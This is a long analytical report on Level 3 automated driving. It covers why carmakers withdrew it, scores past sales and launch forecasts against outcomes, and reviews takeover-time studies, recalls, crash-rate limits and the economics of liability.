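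Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew Level 3 even though they had approvals, working systems and paying customers. Audi, Stellantis, Hyundai and Kia cancelled their launches before finding out how many customers would buy. Every company that had sold or leased a Level 3 car to private customers, including Honda, has now dropped Level 3.

### Whether anyone can order one in December 2026

A private buyer almost certainly can't order a new Level 3 car anywhere in December 2026, though two points are less certain than the rest.

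Sources conflict on whether the new S-Class will get Level 3. SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* reported that the consumer version would have it by the end of the year, but Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that Level 3 was for future models. heise online wrote that it would almost certainly not return in the current generation of the S-Class, and Consumer Reports noted that the new car did not currently offer Drive Pilot. The company's own statements deserve more weight than one report from the unveiling.

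The electric EQS is the other doubtful case. EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose Drive Pilot later in 2026, so the option may have remained available on that model for some months after the S-Class lost it. If a factory order was still possible late in the year, it was most likely for an EQS in Germany. Dealers may also have older cars with the system in stock. Dnistran found it unclear what would happen to customers who already had the feature, and a used car with an expired subscription might not have a working system.

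No Chinese carmaker has filled the gap, because the Changan and Arcfox permits cover only pilot schemes. In early December 2026, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that BYD had put several vehicles on the road under a new test permit. Volkswagen is also still testing and aims to have its technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). Stellantis also described a system as ready, in 2025, but never sold it.

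China appears to want Level 3 cars sold to private buyers. In November, Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026) reported that the province's economic planners were urging carmakers to seek approval for Level 3 models, as part of a plan to increase consumer spending. Counterpoint Research's *Global ADAS Penetration to Reach 94% by 2035* (2026) forecasts that China will move from testing to early commercial use ahead of many other regions. It also reports that Ford and General Motors plan Level 3 cars in the United States within the decade, while Honda and Stellantis have joined Mercedes-Benz and BMW in prioritizing Level 2+.

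### Scoring the sales forecasts

Canalys made the clearest forecast to score. In 2016 it expected Level 3 and Level 4 cars to make up 15 per cent of new passenger car sales worldwide in 2025, which is 11.3 to 12 million vehicles in a market of 75 to 80 million. Berg Insight equates 8.6 per cent of new cars with 7.7 million in its forecast, which implies a market of nearly 90 million, perhaps because it refers to a later year or includes vans. A market of that size would raise the Canalys figure to more than 13 million and make the miss slightly larger.

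A forecast of 11.6 million cars was about 11,600 times the rough estimate of 1,000. If the true number was 3,000, the forecast was still about 3,900 times too high.

The ratio depends heavily on which cars are counted. Canalys counted cars with Level 3 or Level 4 "capabilities", which could include robotaxis and cars that have the hardware but no approved, working function. The table shows how much the ratio changes with the definition. Its robotaxi and hardware figures are illustrative assumptions. The count of 291,000 is the MarketsandMarkets estimate for 2025, which probably includes cars that are only capable of supporting Level 3.

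| What counts | Cars in 2025 | Forecast divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars sold with a working Level 3 option | About 1,000 | 11,600 |
| The same, plus 5,000 new robotaxis | 6,000 | 1,900 |
| MarketsandMarkets' count of "Level 3" cars | 291,000 | 40 |
| Every new car with suitable hardware, if there were 2 million | 2,000,000 | 6 |

The forecast is wrong under any definition that still has anything to do with Level 3. The figure of 291,000 can be found on several websites, but these are not necessarily independent estimates. MarketPublishers' *Level 3 Autonomous Vehicle Market by Region (Asia Pacific, North America, Europe)* gives the same starting figure and growth rate as MarketsandMarkets, and appears to be the same estimate.

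Canalys' *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) counted 11.2 million cars sold with Level 2 features in 2020, almost exactly the number the firm had forecast for Levels 3 and 4 in 2025. Canalys had put Level 2 cars at 1.3 per cent of sales in 2016, and one of its analysts complained that the technology had taken far too long to reach the market in volume. By 2024 Berg Insight put Level 2 at 28.1 per cent of new cars, roughly twenty times the 2016 share, though the two firms may define Level 2 differently.

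Level 2 went from almost nothing to more than 15 per cent of the market in nine years, so it was plausible that another driving technology could do the same. The mistake was to expect this of a system that takes over responsibility from the driver.

McKinsey's forecast for premium cars, made during the pandemic after several launch dates had already slipped, implied 1.5 to 2.4 million cars with Level 3 or higher in 2025. That is at least 1,500 times the likely number. Four more years of evidence had reduced the error by a factor of five to eight, but the forecast was still too inaccurate for planning a factory.

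Forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but we can calculate the sales growth they now require. McKinsey's base scenario from January 2023 put Level 3 and above at 12 per cent of new cars, or about 9.6 million in a market of 80 million. Starting from 1,000 cars in 2025, sales would have to grow more than sixfold every year for five years. McKinsey's earlier base forecast of 5 per cent for Level 3 alone would require more than fivefold growth each year. By comparison, Level 2 sales grew by 78 per cent in 2020, according to Canalys. Such rapid growth in Level 3 is conceivable only if carmakers install the hardware first and enable Level 3 later through software, most likely in China once the authorities allow private sales.

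For shares this close to zero, the ratio of forecast to outcome is a better measure of error than the difference in percentage points. A forecast of 1 per cent for 2025 would have missed by 1 point, one-fifteenth of Canalys's error. But 1 per cent of the market is about 775,000 cars, which is still hundreds of times too many. A supplier using either forecast to decide how many lidar sensors to make would have made far too many.

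BCG's forecast of "large numbers" by 2017 can't be scored at all, because BCG gave no figure.

### Scoring the launch dates

Forecasts of when Level 3 would first go on sale were much more accurate than the sales forecasts, although all those that clearly referred to Level 3 were too early. The table measures each gap from the last day of the forecast year, as with the carmakers' promises.

| Forecast | Forecast date | What happened | Gap |
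|---|---|---|---|
| BCG: traffic-jam autopilot on sale | 2017 | Honda, March 2021 | 38 months |
| Underwood's panel: freeway driving with the driver as backup | 2018 | Honda, March 2021, jams only | 26 months |
| Frost & Sullivan: Level 3 in Europe | 2018 | Mercedes-Benz, May 2022 | 41 months |
| Frost & Sullivan: Level 3 in North America | 2018 | Mercedes-Benz, December 2023 | About 60 months |
| Underwood's panel: freeway driving without a driver as backup | 2019 | No private car by December 2026 | More than 83 months |

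BCG's row is based on the assumption that BCG meant Level 3. If a supervised system counts, BCG was right, because Canalys noted in 2016 that Audi and BMW already sold a "traffic jam assist".

The entry for the panel's driver-backed system is generous, because Underwood asked about a whole freeway journey and Honda's system worked only in congestion. Even the 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot did not meet Underwood's standard. On a literal reading of the question, the system the panel expected in 2018 had still not arrived by December 2026, almost eight years later.

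Honda's launch also came after the panel's middle range, which ended in 2019. The wider range for the fail-safe system, which ended in 2022, was also wrong.

Frost & Sullivan had counted on Tesla, which still sells its system as Level 2. The carmakers that the firm expected to follow were also late, though Mercedes-Benz eventually reached both regions.

Forecasts of timing were therefore typically off by two to five years, while forecasts of sales were off by a factor of a thousand or more. A forecaster who predicted only when the first car would go on sale could have been fairly accurate and still not known how the technology had fared.

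None of these forecasts allowed for a launch followed by a withdrawal, so even one with the correct launch date could soon be wrong about availability. Drive Pilot was available on the S-Class in Germany for about three years and eight months, and BMW's option lasted a little over two years. A private buyer in Germany could order a new S-Class or 7 Series with Level 3 on 31 December of each year from 2022 to 2025, but not in 2021 and almost certainly not in 2026.

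## Takeover experiments, crash reports and recalls

Mercedes-Benz and BMW gave commercial reasons for dropping Level 3, which don't show how safe the cars were. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on drivers taking back control, and some of the main problems were on record by 2013, before most forecasters published a date. The crash and recall record for Level 3 itself is very small, mainly because the cars covered so few kilometres.

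### Five seconds or seven

A Level 3 car has to warn its driver early enough for them to take over. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how early that is with 32 BMW employees in one of the company's simulators. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road until it alerted them.

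After about 15 minutes, while the participants worked on a visual task on a screen, the car ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane. A takeover request sounded five seconds (167 metres) before impact for half of the participants and seven seconds (233 metres) before impact for the others. A separate group of BMW employees drove the same route manually and got no warning.

| Average per group | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
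|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with two extra seconds waited at least one second longer before acting. Both groups braked and swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving all along. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before moving into the next lane, which the researchers had kept empty.

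The experiment gives stronger evidence that distraction makes a driver's takeover worse than that two more seconds of warning make it better. The researchers excluded four participants who had noticed the crash early, which left 28. The difference in peak acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant.

All of this was public before Underwood's panel chose 2018 for automated motorway driving with a human backup, and three years before BMW promised automated driving by 2021. It suggested that a calm handover needs more than seven seconds, but didn't show that Level 3 was impossible. At 120 km/h, the car must recognise a problem 33 metres earlier for each extra second of warning. The roughly ten seconds in Regulation 157 is longer than either warning in the experiment.

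### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time is the time from the request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Only 13 of the studies date from before 2015, so nearly all of this research came after the forecasts of 2014 and early 2015 but before McKinsey's pandemic-era forecasts.

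The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change at a time.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 s longer |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
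| Sound added to a visual request (few studies) | 1.41 s shorter |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which makes the averages hard to interpret. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. A takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they have to.

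The same doubt applies to a widely reported result in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). In a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so the slowest drivers had not been away from driving for long. Some of them may have finished what they were doing before taking over.

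Average takeover times also obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times have the skewed, log-normal shape that Zhang and colleagues found for the averages, about one in 80 such drivers would take longer than ten seconds. A car that meets Regulation 157 would by then have begun to stop itself, so a slow driver wouldn't necessarily crash, but the car may be stopping in a motorway lane.

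*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time can suit all drivers and situations. It proposed that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. Very long warnings are also a problem, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. The proposal is hard to fit into type approval, because an authority can test a fixed number of seconds much more easily than a prediction about a person.

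Takeover times measured in simulators may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues compared an average of 2.72 seconds, drawn mostly from simulator studies, with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The faster time may not apply to Level 3, because people at the wheel of a manufacturer's test car are probably watching the road, and Level 3 drivers don't have to.

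Studies disagree about how surrounding traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that it made takeovers about half a second slower, whereas *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter times. Traffic gives drivers more to check but also more reason to hurry, and which effect is larger probably depends on the scenario.

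### How well drivers regain control

More recent research has paid greater attention to what drivers do after they take the wheel. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) examines how drivers' awareness of the road and spare mental capacity affected several aspects of their driving. Participants took over in a simulator under nine combinations of traffic density and activity, with three of each.

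The largest body of real-road evidence concerns Level 2. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers switching from assisted to manual driving in 99 vehicle models. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers by hand, leaving out those made simply to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. The measure of danger was time to collision, the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged.

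Some of that decline is unavoidable, because brakes take time to slow a car whether the driver or the system applies them. The result shows that the riskiest moment often comes after the human has taken over, but not that the takeover caused the danger, since drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already getting worse.

These were Level 2 drivers, whose job was to watch the road. They had begun to act before the system disengaged in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. A Level 3 driver who has been reading would know less about the traffic at first but would have several seconds' notice if the system works as intended. Nobody has published a comparable collection of Level 3 takeovers.

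### What a single visit can't show

Most of these experiments put a volunteer in a simulator once, often for less than an hour. The volunteer knows the researchers are watching and can usually guess that something will happen. Owners use their cars for years, and the important change in their behavior may come after a hundred smooth trips.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 drivers made the same 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive days. On most days the car gave a 60-second notice followed by a ten-second request to take over. On the fourth day, bad weather triggered an emergency request that gave drivers only ten seconds to take over.

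More than 80 per cent of the participants used their phones while the car drove, from the first day. Some used a laptop or rearranged the cabin around what they were doing. Steering was unstable in the first ten seconds after takeovers, though it improved during the week. Trust rose over the five days, even after the emergency. A week of practice seems to make drivers better at taking over but more willing to stop paying attention. Five days are too few to tell which change matters more in the long run.

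The clearest warning about habituation was an accidental finding in *Misuse or abuse of automation?* by Wörle and Metz. In this simulator study, 30 people used a Level 3 system on six drives of 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers gave them the wording of the German traffic law, which requires the driver to stay alert enough to take over, but about half slept at some point.

The study made sleep more likely than normal. Two of the drives were deliberately monotonous, and one of those started at 6 a.m. after participants had slept for no more than four hours. A simulator also removes the fear of dying. But most of the participants who said they would sleep in a real Level 3 car knew that they were not allowed to, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain the result. Many said they would sleep only once they had some experience with the system.

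The participants who were willing to sleep also made fewer errors when taking over than the others, even though they had more takeovers after sleeping. This complicates the warning, although other experiments by the same researchers found that waking from stable sleep made takeovers considerably worse. The risk was not new, since Wörle and Metz cite a 2004 test-track study in which eight of 30 drivers fell asleep while using a Level 3 system. The driver monitoring required by Regulation 157 should catch some of these cases.

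Studies with real Level 3 cars are few and small. In *Driving with and without automation on the motorway* (2020), 21 people drove a Level 3 system in Germany. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues gave 30 people their first experience of Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz was selling, on a 4 km stretch of the A60 motorway at commuting times.

An average activation lasted 3.2 minutes, close to the short sessions that the commuting example suggested. Two participants tried to change their seating position, which could have slowed a takeover. After Drive Pilot had switched off and only the Level 2 system was running, some let go of the wheel until the car warned them. Nine felt unable to stop monitoring, and four found the trip as tiring as driving themselves.

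The average trust rating rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale after one drive. The sample came from a technical university's volunteer pool, most of them comfortable with technology, and the researchers suspected that people who dislike new technology had stayed away. The researchers did not measure takeover times.

Researchers still use short sessions. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) tested smells and sounds as warnings, using 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with no other task. The researchers left out other tasks to avoid interference, and acknowledged that this limits how widely their results apply. A drive that long can make a driver drowsy, but it can't reproduce the effects of owning the car for months.

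### A recall and a campaign

If drivers had often failed to take over safely in real Level 3 cars, this might have led to a safety recall. In the United States, a manufacturer has to recall cars that have a safety defect or breach a federal safety standard. It must notify the owners and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, and fix the fault for free. A service campaign carries no such duties, and may do no more than improve how a car performs.

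Recalls and service campaigns are easy to confuse in NHTSA's files, because carmakers have to send the agency copies of what they tell dealers about both. In the June 2025 notice about Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz USA entered the 114 cars beside the label "Total Recall Population", on a page headed "Service Campaign Notification". The label is probably left over from a template. The notice describes general performance improvements and mentions no defect.

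A month later, Mercedes-Benz USA's *Driver Assistance System Software Update* (2025) announced another service campaign, covering 150,635 cars. The company sent new driver-assistance software over the air to make the system more stable and robust. This was not a recall either, although a similar update can be the remedy in a recall. Legally, the difference is whether there is a safety defect, which the manufacturer usually judges first.

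No safety recall caused by a Level 3 function is publicly known in the United States, Germany, Japan or China, but one could have gone unnoticed. Recall registers generally list cars by model and component, not by automation level, and a fault in a radar sensor or brake controller could affect Level 3 without the notice mentioning it. Confirming that there were none would require checking every recall of the Honda Legend, the Mercedes S-Class and EQS, and the BMW 7 Series in the countries where they were sold with Level 3 as an option. In China, the first Level 3 models have so far run only in pilot schemes.

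### Recalls at Levels 2 and 4

Automated systems on either side of Level 3 have produced plenty of recalls.

| Company and level | Date | Vehicles | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, Level 4 | November 2023 | 950 | After some collisions, the car might pull over when it should stay still |
| Tesla, Level 2 | December 2023 | About 2.03 million | Controls on Autosteer might not prevent drivers from misusing it |
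| Waymo, Level 4 | February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a towed vehicle would move |
| Waymo, Level 4 | June 2024 | 672 | Car could hit a utility pole |
| Waymo, Level 4 | May 2025 | 1,212 | Car could hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| Xiaomi, Level 2 | September 2025 | 116,887 | Motorway assistant might not recognise, warn of or handle some rare situations |
| Waymo, Level 4 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Car could pass stopped school buses |

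The remedy in every recall was new software. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, issued its recall after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Xiaomi's recall came six months after a crash that killed three people in one of its cars. The assistance system had been on shortly before the crash.

The Level 2 recalls largely concerned the driver's role as backup. Tesla's update added alerts and checks to keep drivers attentive. After further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was enough. In Xiaomi's cars, the danger arose when the system handled a situation poorly and the driver didn't intervene in time. The Level 4 recalls concerned particular driving mistakes, since those cars had no driver to blame or rely on. A Level 3 car could fail in both ways, because it could make a driving mistake while the owner is reading,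 or the owner could fail to respond to a takeover request.

Level 3 is missing from the table largely because its cars have driven so little. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million km with nobody at the wheel by autumn 2025, and the company had filed four recalls by the end of that year, or roughly one per 50 million km. At that rate, a fleet that covered 228,000 km would have 0.005 recalls on average. Waymo's fleet was also small, at 444 cars, but it covered more distance because the cars drove all day.

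### Why a clean record proves little

The estimate of 228,000 km for the American Drive Pilot cars assumes that all 114 cars covered by the 2025 campaign drove 2,000 km each in Level 3. The commuter in the earlier example, who covers 3 km of each trip with the system on, would take about 18 months to reach 2,000 km. The true total is probably lower, because some of the cars may have been unsold.

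Suppose no serious crash happened in that distance. If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in N kilometres is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rN is about 3, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no serious crash would be below 5 per cent, so the upper limit of the rate is about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

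For 228,000 km, the limit is 3/228,000, or one serious crash per 76,000 km. Average American driving is far safer than that, with one police-reported crash per about 850,000 km and one death per about 128 million km in 2023.

| Event | Average US driving, 2023 | Distance without any event needed to rule out a worse rate | Multiple of 228,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to police | One per 850,000 km | 2.6 million km | 11 |
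| Crash with an injury | One per 3 million km | 9 million km | 39 |
| Death | One per 128 million km | 384 million km | 1,700 |

A system much worse than an average driver could therefore still have a clean record over this distance. At the average rate, the 114 cars would have had an expected 0.27 police-reported crashes and a 76 per cent chance of having none. If Level 3 cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, the chance of having none would still be 26 per cent.

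The comparison is rough because Drive Pilot in America worked in slow daytime motorway traffic, where crashes are frequent but usually minor. A fair comparison would use the crash rate of human drivers in the same traffic, which nobody publishes. The table probably makes Level 3 look too safe on deaths, since few people die in crashes at 60 km/h on any kind of motorway.

Handovers may be a better unit than distance, because that is where the experiments found the risk. If a session covers about 2 km, which is 3.2 minutes at just under 40 km/h, then 228,000 km is 114,000 sessions. With no serious crash in any of them, the upper limit on the crash rate is one per 38,000 sessions. A fleet of 100,000 cars with two sessions a day each could have five serious crashes every day without exceeding that limit.

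Adding German data would help, but there is no public count of the equipped cars in Germany, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. If 3,000 cars each drove 2,000 km, they would cover 6 million km, and a record with no events would put the upper limit on the rate at one per 2 million km. That would be enough to show that Level 3 has a lower rate of police-reported crashes than average, but showing the same for deaths would take 64 times the distance.

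American crash reports have a similar gap. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or higher system was on in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window sensibly includes crashes just after a handover, when Wang and Zhou found the smallest margins. But the reports don't include the total distance equipped cars drove, so researchers can use them to identify a particular failure but not to work out how often it happens.

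The 3/N rule also applies to the experiments. If 30 volunteers all take over without crashing, the true crash rate could still be nearly one in ten. Even if none of the 4,556 participants in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis had crashed, the true rate could still have been as high as about one per 1,500 participants. Experiments of that size can show which conditions make a takeover harder, but not whether a Level 3 system is safe enough for millions of handovers.

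## Why the forecasts missed

Carmakers, analysts and safety researchers have given five explanations for the gap between the forecasts and the few Level 3 cars that reached drivers. Each implies a different course of events, so they can be tested against the dates.

| Explanation | Who gives it | What should have happened if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rules came late | Audi in 2020 | Cars and sales follow soon after the rules |
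| Handing control back is unsafe, or costly to make safe | Takeover researchers, some analysts | Makers keep to slow, simple traffic or never launch |
| The maker takes on liability | Company lawyers, many analysts | Makers avoid Level 3 but sell supervised systems freely |
| Buyers saw little use for the price | BMW and Mercedes-Benz | Cars launch and few people buy, but more useful versions sell better |
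| Level 2+ gave most of the comfort for less | Industry analysts | Level 3 disappears when good Level 2+ systems arrive |

### Rules that came late

In 2020, Audi complained that no authority had a process for approving its system. This was largely fair in Europe, where UN Regulation 157 took effect only in January 2021. Level 3 cars did arrive after that. Mercedes-Benz had an approval within 11 months of the regulation taking effect, although BMW's first deliveries came after 38 months.

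Legal approval did not lead to high sales. In Japan, the law allowed Level 3 driving by the time Honda's car was ready, but Honda built only 100. By the time Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew their Level 3 systems in 2026, the regulation had allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h for three years, and neither company had used the full range.

A delay also explains little of the error in the sales forecasts. Canalys expected about 11.6 million Level 3 and Level 4 cars to be sold in 2025. If that forecast assumed that sales would double every year, starting three years late would divide it by eight, to about 1.45 million. Actual sales were probably around 1,000.

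The rules probably did more damage by differing from country to country. S&P Global notes that only a few countries, including Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany, have written Regulation 157 into national law, so Level 3 has been limited mainly to German roads. Mercedes-Benz complained that rules also differed between American states. These differences reduced the number of possible buyers, but they don't explain why so few people bought Level 3 in Germany, where the law was complete.

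Audi's plans for the United States also weaken its explanation. American carmakers and importers certify their own cars, so the missing European procedure was no obstacle there. Yet Motor Authority reported that Audi never planned to offer Traffic Jam Pilot in the United States, because it thought the market and infrastructure weren't ready. American A8s had the sensors for the system but lacked the redundant steering and brakes.

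### A driver who has stopped watching

People who stress the handover problem argue that a driver who has been reading is poorly prepared to take over. The manufacturer can give the driver more warning, which requires the car to recognise trouble from further away, or make the car safe without the driver, which is close to building Level 4. Otherwise, it has to limit the system to traffic so slow that a bad handover does little harm.

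The research firm TechInsights applied this argument to BMW in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026). It accepted that the narrow operating domain and the 6,000-euro price kept the system a novelty for most buyers. But it found BMW's explanation about demand and profit incomplete, because the handover problem was "managed rather than solved".

Carmakers managed the problem of handing control back to the driver by keeping speeds low and adding a ten-second warning, a camera on the driver and an automatic stop. Every Level 3 car was limited to about 60 km/h or less at launch. The takeover experiments had given good reasons for such caution before most of the forecasts appeared.

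The handover problem can account for the kind of product that carmakers built, but something else must explain why they withdrew it when they did. Drivers were as slow to take over in 2022, when Mercedes-Benz launched its system, as in 2026, when it stopped offering it. There is also no public evidence that handovers went badly in customers' cars, though customers used the systems so little that there would probably be none even if they had.

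### Who answers for a crash

In 2021 Hetzner reported that car executives preferred to improve their driver-assistance systems because that left the legal risk with the driver. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above.

In Germany, the keeper's insurer pays the victim first and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. At Level 2, the manufacturer can reply that the driver should have been watching. At Level 3, it loses that defence unless the driver ignored a takeover request or some other obvious sign of trouble.

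The expected cost of ordinary crashes seems too small to have deterred anyone. At the average American crash rate, the 114 Drive Pilot cars in the United States would have had about 0.27 police-reported crashes in 18 months. At a made-up figure of $50,000 per crash, that comes to $13,500, or about 3 per cent of the $427,500 Mercedes-Benz would have received in subscriptions over the same period if every owner had subscribed.

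A single fatal crash could also cost the maker far more than the average claim and damage its brand, so the maker wants a lot of proof that the system is safe before it accepts liability. BMW estimated that this could take 700 million kilometres of testing.

The maker's responsibility for the car also affects the hardware. Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the news agency dpa that nearly all manufacturers fit cameras, radar and laser sensors from Level 3 upwards. He said a car could in theory drive with cameras alone, but not safely enough for its maker to take responsibility (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026)).

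Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW all accepted liability in some form, so it was not an absolute barrier. But the liability explanation has an advantage over those that companies gave after withdrawing, because the engineers Underwood surveyed in 2014 had already named liability the hardest barrier.

### Too little use for the price

Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold a working product, found few buyers and stopped. Weak demand therefore fits the events of 2022 to 2026 closely. It doesn't explain the launch dates missed before then, when there was nothing to buy. Audi, Stellantis and Hyundai could also only guess at demand, because they never sold their systems.

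The companies also measured demand only for Level 3 systems that worked in narrow conditions, and few buyers for those doesn't mean few buyers for Level 3 in general. BMW's system was limited to 60 km/h and, according to BMWBlog, did not work in rain, in construction zones, at toll plazas or below 3°C.

The earlier commuter example shows how much the domain matters. With the first German version of Drive Pilot, the driver could look away for about 33 hours a year, at a cost of 60 euros an hour. If the system worked at all motorway speeds, day and night, on dry roads, it would cover 18 km of the 40 km trip. Assuming a quarter of that distance is in dense traffic at 40 km/h and the rest flows at 80 km/h, the driver could look away for about 17 minutes each way, or 124 hours a year. If the system's price stayed the same, each hour would cost 16 euros.

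The one small test of whether a wider domain would attract buyers came in Germany, where Mercedes-Benz raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h without raising the price. It still dropped the option for lack of interest, according to heise online. This counts against the idea that a somewhat better version would have sold well. But the faster version was on sale for only about a year, in cars near the end of their model cycle, and it still worked only in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

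### Most of the comfort for a quarter of the price

The arrival of more capable Level 2+ systems, which drivers must supervise, best explains the timing of the withdrawals. BMW and Mercedes-Benz each dropped Level 3 in the model update that introduced such a system. BMW had already sold Level 2 and Level 3 together in one car, and BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* announced the first approval for that combination. A 7 Series buyer could therefore compare hands-free driving on much of a motorway trip with being allowed to look away in a traffic jam.

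Competition from Level 2+ can't explain why Audi and others missed their dates from 2018 to 2020, because few drivers in Europe could buy a good hands-free system then. But BMW's Frank Weber mentioned that competition in 2021, so the prospect of it may have weakened the case for Level 3 some years before the withdrawals.

Supervised systems have spread quickly since then. UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance, leaves responsibility with the driver, so a maker can sell an approved system widely with fewer legal changes. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Finland accepted a provisional Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system, which allowed drivers to use it at once. Tesla had removed references to autonomous driving to satisfy regulators.

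Mercedes-Benz plans to introduce hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on German and American motorways in stages from the end of 2026. dpa described a test drive on the A81 in which the car overtook repeatedly while the driver's hands lay in their lap. Japanese carmakers plan Level 2++ cars from the 2027 financial year (Ziegler, *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan* (2026)).

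Global counts rarely separate Level 2+ from ordinary Level 2. Counterpoint Research estimates that 66 per cent of new cars in 2025 had some form of driver assistance or automation, and expects Level 2 alone to reach 65 per cent by 2035. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that the consultancy Capgemini forecasts the driver assistance market will grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s.

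Comparing Level 2+ with Level 3 is informative because the same companies sold both to similar buyers, for the same motorways and in the same years. Buyers did not reject automated driving as such, and the technology could steer a car at 130 km/h. The main difference between the two was who had to watch the road and answer for mistakes. Price and speed also differed, but largely because of this.

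### How the causes feed one another

A manufacturer may be liable for any mistake the system makes while the driver is reading, so it allows the system only in slow, simple traffic. Because owners can rarely use it, few people buy it, and the manufacturer has few sales over which to spread its costs. Mobility Global, an automotive data firm cited by 快科技, makes part of the same argument, saying that limited operating range, high cost and infrequent use leave Level 3 with too little commercial value.

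If a company spends F on developing and proving a system, sells N of them, and pays c for the extra hardware in each car, it breaks even at a price of F/N + c. With invented values of 300 million euros for F and 3,000 euros for c, the price would have to be 103,000 euros at 3,000 sales. At 100,000 sales it would be 6,000 euros, which is what BMW charged. At the rough estimate of 1,000 Level 3 cars a year worldwide, selling 100,000 would take a century.

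Low sales also make caution harder to overcome. A small fleet covers too few kilometres to show that the system is safe at higher speeds, and a maker with few customers has little reason to seek approval in another country. The five causes reinforce one another, so it makes little sense to give each a percentage of the blame. Earlier rules would only have started the cycle sooner, and a price cut alone would have increased the loss on each car.

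S&P Global expects later Level 3 programmes to be more viable for reasons such as cheaper sensors and better development tools, which would lower both F and c in the formula. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz's next Level 3 system will share most of its hardware with the company's Level 2++ cars, so Mercedes-Benz can also spread much of the cost over buyers of those cars. If F fell to 100 million euros and c to 1,500 euros, the break-even volume at a price of 6,000 euros would fall from 100,000 cars to about 22,000. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes the wider industry as taking this route, using Level 2+ to build up data, revenue and regulatory groundwork.

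S&P Global still expects Level 3 to advance more slowly than Level 2+, because cheaper parts don't change who is liable or make national laws consistent.

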